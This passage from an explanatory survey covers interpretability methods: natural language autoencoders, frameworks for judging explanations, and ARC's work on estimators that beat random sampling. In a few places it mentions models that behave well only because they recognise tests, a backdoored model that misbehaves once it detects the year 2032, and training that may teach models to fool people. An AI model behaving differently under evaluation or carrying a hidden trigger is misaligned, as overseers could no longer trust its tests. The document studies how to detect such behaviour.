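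Lek and colleagues also measure something close to the bits an explanation saves. They ask a separate language model questions about the original text, and compare the probability it gives to the right answer with and without the explanation. Their main measure is a harder test that compares the explanation with one written for a similar text that has a different answer. For example, an explanation of "Alice lent Bob a book" should help the model say who lent the book, while an explanation of "Bob lent Alice a book" should mislead it. This measure rose from 0.9–1.6 bits to 1.7–3.5 bits within the first few hundred training updates. They don't subtract the length of the explanation.

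The explanations became less reliable as they became more informative. For four NLAs released by Anthropic, between 76% and 93% of the claims in the explanations were unsupported or contradicted by the original text. Lek and colleagues found that this share rose during training, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that it stayed roughly flat.

Part of the problem may be that training rewards a low squared error instead of bits saved. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The word "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions, so it saves one bit. But it doesn't reduce the squared error, because left and right average to zero, which was already the best single guess. Lek and colleagues replaced this reward with one based on how probable the activation is given the text, which does reward the word. Their version was about as useful to the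 reader, and the share of unsupported or contradicted claims fell from 78–84% to 61–73%.

### Why a low price doesn't make a good explanation

When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs without first teaching them to write summaries, some runs degenerated into garbled text even as reconstruction improved. The verbalizer and reconstructor train together, so they can develop a code that nobody else can read. A score that relies on a machine reader doesn't protect against this. It is less of a problem with a human reader, because someone who misreads a label makes worse predictions, and correcting them takes more bits.

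The bit count also leaves out what the reader already knows. "Legal citations" takes about 20 bits only because the reader has already learned what a citation looks like. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) observes that explanations "often need their own explanations". Its example is the label "years between 2000 and 2003", which might or might not cover the phrase "the year before 2002". Leaving out the reader's knowledge also favours concepts that people already have names for. If a network uses a simple concept with no common name, the label for that concept may have to be long.

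The bit count also leaves out the work of applying a label. "Active when the number of tokens so far is prime" is a short label, but a reader would have to count every token and check whether each total is prime. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) asked people to work through models step by step, and found that they took longer when the models had more operations. Some spent over 30 minutes on a neural network.

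A good prediction also doesn't show what causes a feature to be active. In a collection of court opinions, a feature that responds to "v." between two names might look like a detector of legal citations. Testing it on a list of football matches could reveal the difference. Even an accurate account of what activates the feature wouldn't show how it affects the network's output. Learning that requires an intervention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took an NLA's explanation of a model that was about to rhyme with "rabbit" and changed the rabbit to a mouse. They rebuilt activations from both versions and pushed the model in the direction of the difference between them. This changed the rhyme about half the time, which is some evidence that the model was using what the text described.

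A text can identify an activation while describing it wrongly. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compared how well true accounts of activations and other texts reconstruct those activations. The true account reconstructed the activation better in all 320 comparisons with accounts of other activations, but in only 56% to 64% of comparisons with fluent versions of itself containing one, two or four false claims. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) likewise argues that successful reconstruction shows only that the text contains enough information to rebuild the activation.

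This could matter when people use NLAs in practice. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether NLAs could help an auditor find out what a model knows, whether a hint misled it, and whether it had made something up without saying so. Performance on every test improved early in training, but further training sometimes made it worse.

### Brevity among the explanatory virtues

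*Evaluating Explanations*, by Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi, separates brevity from the other things a good explanation needs. Their *Explanatory Virtues Framework* draws on four traditions in the philosophy of science. They use "virtue" to mean a property that makes an explanation more likely to be true.

Simplicity is one virtue of an explanation, and it can be measured in three ways. *Parsimony* counts the entities in an explanation, as L0 counts active features. *Conciseness* is the explanation's description length in bits, given the reader's background knowledge. *Complexity* is the length of the shortest program that generates the explanation. A two-part code measures conciseness with its first part and accuracy with its second, whose length depends on the probability that the explanation assigns to the data.

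Most of the other virtues need separate tests. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider two of them essential: an explanation must trace a chain of causes, and it must make predictions that could turn out to be wrong. An explanation is *fruitful* if it predicts data that weren't available when someone came up with it. It has *unification* if it connects different observations, and it is *nomological* if it appeals to general laws.

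An explanation is *hard to vary* if changing its details would spoil it. The formal definition closely resembles MDL. The test is whether any small edit could increase the logarithm of the explanation's accuracy, minus its complexity. With both terms in bits, this is the same as testing whether an edit could lower the two-part total. But the underlying idea also concerns whether details are interchangeable, which a bit count doesn't measure. In an example adapted from the physicist David Deutsch, a Greek myth says winter comes because the goddess Demeter misses her daughter. Naming Demeter adds bits, but replacing her with another goddess would not change the predictions or, if the names are equally long, the number of bits. The explanation that the Earth's axis is tilted has no interchangeable parts like this.

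Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply the framework to four methods.

| Method | Main strengths | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering inputs or activations | Testable predictions; fewer clusters give a simpler account | No causal explanation; may predict new cases poorly |
| SAEs, including those scored in bits | Accuracy, simplicity and tests on new data | Features may have little effect on the output; easy to vary |
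| Circuits | Causal and testable | Little connection between circuits; no general laws |
| Compact proofs | Causal and precise; reward both accuracy and simplicity | Not yet workable for much larger models |

The two authors regard compact proofs as especially promising because they take so many virtues into account. Their ratings follow a published rubric but are still judgements. They also credit description length with preventing undesired feature splitting in SAEs. This seems too generous, because splitting rare features can save bits even when those features seldom occur together.

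The framework explains why brevity is necessary but not enough. A complete record of a network's computation on an input is accurate, causal and easy to test, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi reject it as a good explanation because it doesn't compress anything.

### Testing explanations on people

Experiments are needed to show whether people understand an explanation better when it gives a shorter total. Existing studies have mostly varied the length or complexity of the explanation alone. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), longer explanations made people slower and less satisfied but had little effect on their accuracy. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) reports six experiments across two subject areas. The number of new concepts affected response times in both areas, while the number of lines had a statistically significant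 effect in only one. Repeating variables had no significant effect in either.

These results suggest that saving bits can make an explanation harder to read. A standard way to shorten a message is to define a term once and reuse it, but people in the 2018 study consistently took longer when the explanation defined new concepts explicitly. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) treats it as well established that complex explanations are harder for people to use. Its user study included only two-dimensional data, partly to avoid overloading participants.

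None of these studies used bits to score feature labels. A more direct test would give people labels of different lengths, ask them to predict where each feature is active, and calculate how many bits are still needed to record the actual activity given their predictions. Lek and colleagues do something similar with a language model as the reader. With people, the experimenter should also report how long each prediction took, since a label could score well in bits and still take too long to use.

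## Moving from small circuits to whole networks

The logic circuit had 15 gates, so someone who knew how Hilton had built it could explain it by hand. Nobody can do that for a network with billions of weights. In 2024, ARC planned to automate the work. An explanation would have free parameters, as a network does, and a training procedure would adjust them in small steps to reduce the total surprise. This would happen while the network was training, so that the explanation could develop along with the network's behaviour. ARC didn't expect people to be able to read the explanation. An algorithm called an *estimator* would use it to predict what the network does, including on inputs too rare to turn up in testing.

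### Tracking which activations vary together

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a small example of what such an explanation could contain. A circuit outputs TRUE if x1 and x2 are both TRUE and x2 and x3 are both TRUE. Each input is independently TRUE half the time. *Mean propagation* passes only the average of each signal forward and treats the signals as independent. Both inputs in each pair are TRUE a quarter of the time, so mean propagation estimates 1/16 for the output, but the right answer is 1/8 because x2 belongs to both pairs. The missing 1/16 is the covariance of the two pairs, a measure of how much they vary together. An explanation can be a list of covariances for the estimator to track, and here one entry is enough.

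The same idea works for a neural network. The estimator treats the activations at each layer as normally distributed and calculates their means and variances from those of the previous layer. Its free parameters are switches, one for each pair of activations. The estimator tracks a pair's covariance if the switch is on and otherwise treats the two activations as independent.

The surprise of the behaviour is then easy to calculate, because the estimator assigns each output a probability. The surprise of the explanation is harder to calculate, and there are at least three ways to measure it.

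The first is description length. A layer with 768 activations has 294,528 pairs of activations, so naming one pair takes 18.2 bits. The pair's covariance takes no further bits because the estimator calculates it from the weights. Naming ten pairs takes 182 bits, so if tracking them makes a yes-or-no output half a bit less surprising on each input, the explanation starts to save bits after 364 inputs. As with the logic circuit, whether the explanation saves bits overall depends on how many inputs the scorer counts, and a network that takes continuous numbers has infinitely many possible inputs.

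The second is *information gain*, which measures how far the explanation changes the predicted distribution of the activations. For two normally distributed activations with correlation r, it is ½ log2(1/(1 − r²)) bits per input. If r is 0.5, that is 0.21 bits, so ten separate pairs use 2.1 bits on every input. Explaining a yes-or-no output with a baseline of one bit can save at most one bit per input, so by this measure the same explanation always uses more bits than it saves, however many inputs the scorer counts.

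The third is computing time. It avoids a weakness of description length, which depends on what the estimator already includes. Setting all 294,528 switches one by one takes 294,528 bits, but turning on a built-in option to track every covariance takes only one bit, even though the computation is the same. Carrying a full table of covariances through a layer of this size takes about 1,536 times as many operations as carrying the means alone. Running one input through the layer takes about as long as carrying the means, so one could run about 1,536 inputs in the same time as carrying the covariances and look at the results. ARC's later test relies on comparisons of this kind.

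Some errors remain no matter which covariances the estimator tracks. Suppose the first layer of a network applies a scrambling function to its input and passes on both the input and the scrambled bit. The second layer applies the same function to the input and checks that the two bits match, so the output is always TRUE. But a normal distribution can't represent the link between the input and its scrambled bit, so an estimator that works layer by layer gives TRUE a probability of one half, which leaves one bit of surprise. To remove that bit, an explanation would have to cover both layers and include the fact that the same function appears twice.

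### Facts with no explanation inside the network

GPT-2 predicts "Obama" after "Barack" for a reason that lies in American politics and that no study of the weights would uncover. Within the network, this is an *empirical regularity*, a brute fact about the training data. Surprise accounting can handle it because an explanation can state the fact without explaining its origin. Naming one token out of 50,257 takes 15.6 bits, far fewer than an account of the 2008 election would take.

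Other facts are harder to classify. Suppose a network has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, and uses both facts, but nothing in it connects them. An explanation that derives both from gravity might have a lower total surprise than one that lists them separately, so a search for the lowest total could put its effort into rediscovering Newton's theory, which plays no part in how the network works. There are endless facts like this, and the search might use up its computing budget before it reached anything important. ARC called the problem of dividing the search's effort *capacity allocation*.

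The opposite mistake is to accept too much as brute fact. Suppose a model behaves well on 1,000 test prompts. If we treat good behaviour on each prompt as having a 50% chance, the results contain 1,000 bits of surprise, and any real reason for the behaviour would save most of them. But if the scorer accepts "the model behaves well when asked" as a regularity in the data, like "Obama" after "Barack", stating it might take 20 bits and leave nothing to explain. The model might behave well only because it has learned to recognise tests, and the scorer couldn't learn that from this explanation.

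ARC considered allocating the effort by attaching a catastrophe detector to the network's output. The explanation would then only need to cover the parts of the network that affect how often the detector goes off. This defines what matters in principle, but ARC had no method for tracing that importance back through the detector and into the network.

The network's behaviour may also depend on things outside it. If a model solves problems by running Python code, any explanation of its success has to include the fact that the interpreter works. That fact can't be found in the weights, so a scorer would have to decide how much of the outside world the explanation may take for granted.

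### Matching random sampling

In 2025, ARC adopted a test that doesn't require counting the bits each fact uses. ARC says its earlier work had no particular benchmark for deciding when an estimate was good enough. The new benchmark is random sampling, which means running the network on randomly chosen inputs and averaging the outputs.

Sampling is hard to beat for estimating the probability of common events, but it is useless for very rare ones. In an example from the same post, a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The catastrophe has a probability of 10^−18, so seeing one would take about 10^18 samples. Someone who understood the structure could estimate the probability of each condition separately, using about three million samples in total, and multiply the results.

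The *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that understanding should never do worse than sampling. In its first version, it applies to a network M with parameters θ and random inputs x. For each kind of network, there should be an estimator G that works as follows. Whatever the parameters, some explanation π, no longer than a constant times the length of θ, should satisfy

(G(θ, π, ε) − E[M(x)])² ≤ ε² × Var[M(x)]

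for every tolerance ε. E[M(x)] is the network's average output and Var[M(x)] is the variance of its output. The right-hand side is the average squared error from 1/ε² random samples, and G may take no longer than a constant times the time needed to run them. For example, if ε is 0.01, G has about as much time as 10,000 runs of the network. If the output is yes half the time, the variance is 0.25, and G's estimate has to be within 0.005 of the true average.

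Researchers have to choose the estimator before seeing the parameters, just as the sender and receiver in MDL have to agree on a code before seeing the data. Otherwise, the estimator could have the answer for one particular network built in.

Ordinary sampling already achieves this accuracy on average in the time allowed, so the principle would be trivial if it didn't also require the estimator to be *mechanistic*. ARC has no formal definition of this term. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an overview by one of ARC's researchers, describes it as never assuming that unchecked behaviour resembles behaviour that has been checked.

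Suppose an estimator starts from an estimate of 0 for the average output of a network with n yes-or-no inputs. It then runs the network on 100 of the 2^n possible inputs, and the output is 1 every time. A sampling method would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator should return 100/2^n, because the runs give it no structural reason to change its estimate for the other inputs. If the output is always 1, ARC expects there to be a short explanation of why, and the estimator may return 1 once it has that explanation.

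A mechanistic estimator may still check randomly chosen inputs, as long as it doesn't generalize from them. This makes it harder to tell whether a given algorithm qualifies as mechanistic, and so harder to say what would refute the principle.

### Why understanding might keep up

ARC's confidence comes from what it calls the no-coincidence principle, the belief that every sufficiently surprising regularity has a reason. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs TRUE on 49% of inputs, while mean propagation predicts 50%. About 10,000 samples are enough to detect the difference. Under the principle, if the gap is too large to be chance, it must come from some structure that an explanation can describe.

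Perhaps only the first ten input bits matter. Then there are only 1,024 cases, and a 49 to 51 split among them could easily occur by chance. The explanation includes the fact that the other 90 bits have no effect. It doesn't need to include the 49%, because the estimator can compute that by checking all 1,024 cases.

If there is only time to check 512 of the 1,024 outputs, the estimator counts those and treats the rest as coin tosses. ARC expects this to be only somewhat better than sampling. If the outputs behave like independent coin tosses, its squared error would be about a quarter of that from 512 random samples. This advantage is smallest when half of the outputs are checked. ARC uses this example to show why it aims only to match sampling, but even here there is some room to beat it.

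### An explanation that only states the answer

The first version of the principle has a loophole. The explanation can consist of only the network's average output, which the estimator can repeat. Specifying a number between 0 and 1 to within 0.005 takes about 7 bits, far below the length limit.

To close the loophole, ARC gives the network a second input, c, which stands for context and acts as a question. For a language model, c could be the beginning of a text and x a random continuation. The estimator has to be accurate on average over random questions:

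E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x[M(c, x)]].

Here E_x and Var_x are the average and variance over random inputs for one question, and E_c is the average over questions. The explanation π must be the same for every question.

Suppose a network has a trillion parameters of 16 bits each and the explanation may be equally long. At 7 bits per answer, the explanation could list about 2^41 answers. If each question is 100 bits long, the list covers only one question in 2^59, so it hardly helps. If the questions were only 20 bits long, the answers to all of them, about a million, would fit easily. The averaging therefore prevents this cheat only when there are many more questions than answers that fit in the explanation.

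The estimator can't be accurate on every question, because a question could encode an arbitrary program for the network to run, and π, which must be fixed beforehand, couldn't explain them all. ARC's more recent view is that someone who picks a very specific question of n bits may need to supply another n bits of advice. This resembles the comparison between surprise and selection in the circuit example. Finding one bad question among a million takes about 20 bits of selection, so it would be fair to allow another 20 bits of explanation.

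### What happens to the bits

The new test treats every part of the account differently.

| | Surprise accounting | Matching sampling principle |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the explanation | Every bit adds to the total | Free up to roughly the size of the network |
| Accuracy | Bits of surprise left in the behaviour | Squared error, compared with that of sampling |
| Computation | Surprising results add bits | No longer than sampling would take |
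| Choice of probabilities | A reference class for the stated facts | A distribution of questions and inputs |

The test no longer measures a net saving. An explanation of 23 bits and one of 50 bits count as equally good if both stay within the limit and support equally accurate estimates. Nobody has to decide whether it takes one bit or four to state that a gate is an OR, but the test also doesn't reward brevity within the limit. An explanation could even be a copy of the network's weights, which would be within the limit but would add nothing to what the estimator already has.

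ARC gives two reasons for setting the limit at about the size of the network. An explanation that trains alongside the network has to be about as quick to update as the network is. ARC also thinks it would be an outrageous coincidence for an object to have much more independent structure than its own size.

The test still depends on a probability distribution, which Christiano and colleagues had hoped to avoid. It averages over random questions, so an estimator could pass under one distribution of questions and fail under another. The choice of distribution is at least more visible than the choice of a reference class, because whoever sets the test has to state it.

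### Explaining everything except the data

In 2026, ARC took a bolder position on brute facts, holding that everything about a purely computational system should have an explanation. For instance, it should be possible to predict how much losing its queen lowers a chess-playing network's chance of winning against a given opponent, and to do so more accurately than by playing out games. ARC had earlier been prepared to treat the value of a queen as a brute fact, which was dangerous because the same reasoning would allow a model's honesty to be treated as one too.

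ARC also says that explaining such systems no longer requires anything like capacity allocation. One explanation of about the network's size has to support answers to all typical questions, so nobody has to choose which behaviours to explain. Details without any pattern don't belong in the explanation, because the estimator can work them out when it has more time. The problem with gravity also becomes less serious, because a shorter explanation no longer scores better. There is therefore no reason to connect the apple and the Moon unless doing so improves the estimates.

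Facts about the world still need separate treatment, because analyzing a network cannot reveal, for example, how often people ask it for help with homework. ARC's overview allows ordinary sampling for these facts because nobody has optimized the world to look good to people, whereas training has heavily optimized the model's parameters to do so, and possibly to fool them.

In the simplest case, the distribution of the inputs is estimated from samples, and the rest is calculated mechanistically. Suppose x is normally distributed with a variance of 1 and an unknown mean, whose true value is 1, and we want the average of x². Averaging x² over T samples gives a squared error of about 6/T. Using the samples to estimate the mean, then calculating the average of x² from it, gives about 4/T. Knowing the shape of the distribution therefore reduces the squared error by a third without more data.

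Real text lacks this convenient shape, so allocating capacity again means choosing which facts about the data to model. ARC proposes to prefer simple facts. That "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple, while "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a method that favours simple facts should try to derive it from others. This is plausible, but it still requires a way to measure how complicated a fact is. It is also only a plan so far, and according to the overview, ARC has spent very little time thinking concretely about real data.

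### Networks with random weights

The firmest results are for untrained networks. Random weights are a useful place to start because they probably contain little special structure. In the principle's notation, the weights are the random question c, and θ and π are both empty, so these results test the estimator without testing any explanation.

ARC began with half-spaces, where the task is to estimate how often a random direction lies within 90 degrees of all k other random directions. The solution adds one of the k directions at a time and keeps a polynomial approximation of the result. According to ARC, the same approach works for the permanent of a matrix of random +1s and −1s, and for the chance that random inputs satisfy a random logical formula.

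Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) moved on to neural networks in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. (Gabriel Wu, from the sudoku example, is a different person.) The MLPs are networks of alternating weight matrices and nonlinear functions. The estimator receives the weights of one network and has to estimate its average output over normally distributed inputs.

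The method, *cumulant propagation*, extends the tracking of means and covariances to higher-order cumulants. Cumulants are summary statistics of a distribution. The first-order ones are means, the second-order ones are variances and covariances, and the higher-order ones measure departures from a normal distribution. In the first layer, each neuron receives a normally distributed sum with a mean of 0 and a variance of about 2. The neuron outputs zero if the sum is negative and the sum itself otherwise, so its average output is about 0.56. Each neuron in the next layer receives a randomly weighted sum of many such outputs, which is again close to normally distributed. This sum is closer to normal in wider networks, so ignoring high-order cumulants causes less error in the estimate.

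Statistics in which the same neuron appears more than once can be much larger than those in which every neuron is different. When Wu and colleagues left out the special treatment of the repeated-neuron statistics, the error stopped shrinking as the network got wider.

They proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a strict enough tolerance, their best algorithm reaches a given error ε in time proportional to n/ε², where n is the width. Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², so at large widths the algorithm is faster by a factor proportional to n. The proof covers networks whose nonlinear functions are polynomials, but the experiments mostly used ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

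In networks 256 neurons wide, the best versions had an error about 1,000 times lower than sampling for the same number of operations with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times lower with four. With eight, they did worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants. More evenly spread sampling improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of at most about 10, so a weak baseline doesn't explain the shallow results. These results do depend on counting operations rather than measuring running time, because a small share of the operations takes up most of the running time in the current code.

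The results on rare events matter more for ARC's purpose. Wu and colleagues changed the last step so that the network output whether a value exceeded 3, and chose networks where this was unlikely. Their algorithm used about as many operations as drawing 5,695 samples. Its relative error was less than 30% for probabilities of about two in a million, and it beat every alternative they tried down to about two in 100 million. Drawing 5,695 samples would usually produce no such event, and so an estimate of zero. If the event then happened, its surprise in bits would be infinite under that estimate, while an estimate 30% too low would add only about half a bit.

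*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) illustrates why this matters for safety with a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Samples from today's inputs might never include the trigger, but the abnormal behaviour could become common in 2032.

### A contest for deeper networks

Depth is the estimator's main weakness, even in untrained networks. Wu and colleagues conjecture that if the estimator tracks cumulants up to order K, its error grows no faster than (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers. Going from two hidden layers to eight would multiply this bound by 64 for K = 3 and by 256 for K = 4.

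To find better methods, ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd opened the White-Box Estimation Challenge in May 2026. Contestants write a program that receives a random network's weights and estimates the average output of each neuron in the last layer. AIcrowd scores each program by multiplying its squared error by the share of the computing budget it used, or by a half if the share is smaller, so that an inaccurate program can't win on speed alone. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) and *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) give the network sizes and budgets. The last two columns below follow from these figures.

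| Round | Width | Layers | Layers ÷ width | Samples the budget would buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 1/32 | about 65,000 |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 1/8 | about 65,000 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 | about 65,000 |

If the conjecture about depth is right, Phase 1 was by far the hardest round for ARC's own method. The Phase 2 networks have the same ratio of layers to width as the four-layer networks on which the method beat sampling by a factor of 10 to 100. Phase 2 submissions close on 17 October 2026.

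The challenge rules allow any method, including sampling. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC says it strongly expects the best possible algorithm to avoid sampling entirely. A winning entry based on sampling would be evidence against this for networks of the sizes tested, but it wouldn't refute a conjecture about what is possible in principle.

### Networks that have learned something

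Training creates the structure that explanations are supposed to describe, so experiments on random networks don't test the central claim. ARC says that accurate estimators are hard to design even for tiny trained networks. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train one small random network to imitate another, by adjusting its weights to lower the estimated error. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, which they suggest may be because their guarantees cover only random weights.

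The first trained network that ARC seriously attempted to explain has one very wide hidden layer, with random incoming weights and trained outgoing ones. Cumulant propagation isn't reliable here, because training can make the high-order cumulants the largest. The explanation instead lists the coefficients of a polynomial that approximates the network, and ARC believes it can learn these coefficients while the network trains. The estimator then has to sum an infinite series built from them. In 2025, ARC reported that it could compute this sum by brute force if the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input, but had only a partial solution otherwise.

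The principle also has to cover how to find explanations, since one that nobody can find is useless. In the "train and explain" version, an algorithm follows the network's training and builds π in about the same time as training takes, which would roughly double the computation needed. ARC has the algorithm follow training because the finished weights alone may not be enough. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient method can learn anything from its code beyond what it outputs. If training produced weights like that, a record of how they developed might be the only way to explain them.

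The estimator doesn't have to check the explanation either. Unlike a compact proof, an explanation here may include a claim the estimator has to take on trust, such as that the training procedure searched through many candidates and kept an unusual one. ARC notes that a version with checking would have to multiply the allowed time by the size of the network.

Description length may still matter. ARC's best guess is that an explanation should be some kind of compressed description of the network. If structure always makes a network compressible, an estimator that works on incompressible networks could be applied to the compressed form of any other network. But the shortest description isn't necessarily the most useful. AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, without any training data, so a short program and a random seed are enough to reproduce its weights, but only by repeating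 all of its training. The overview suggests that the explanation might be a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run.

Nobody has shown that this works. The same overview says that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial case in which an explanation points out structure and an estimator uses it. It also says that good toy examples would be a huge win, and that continued failure to find them would be "a huge red flag".
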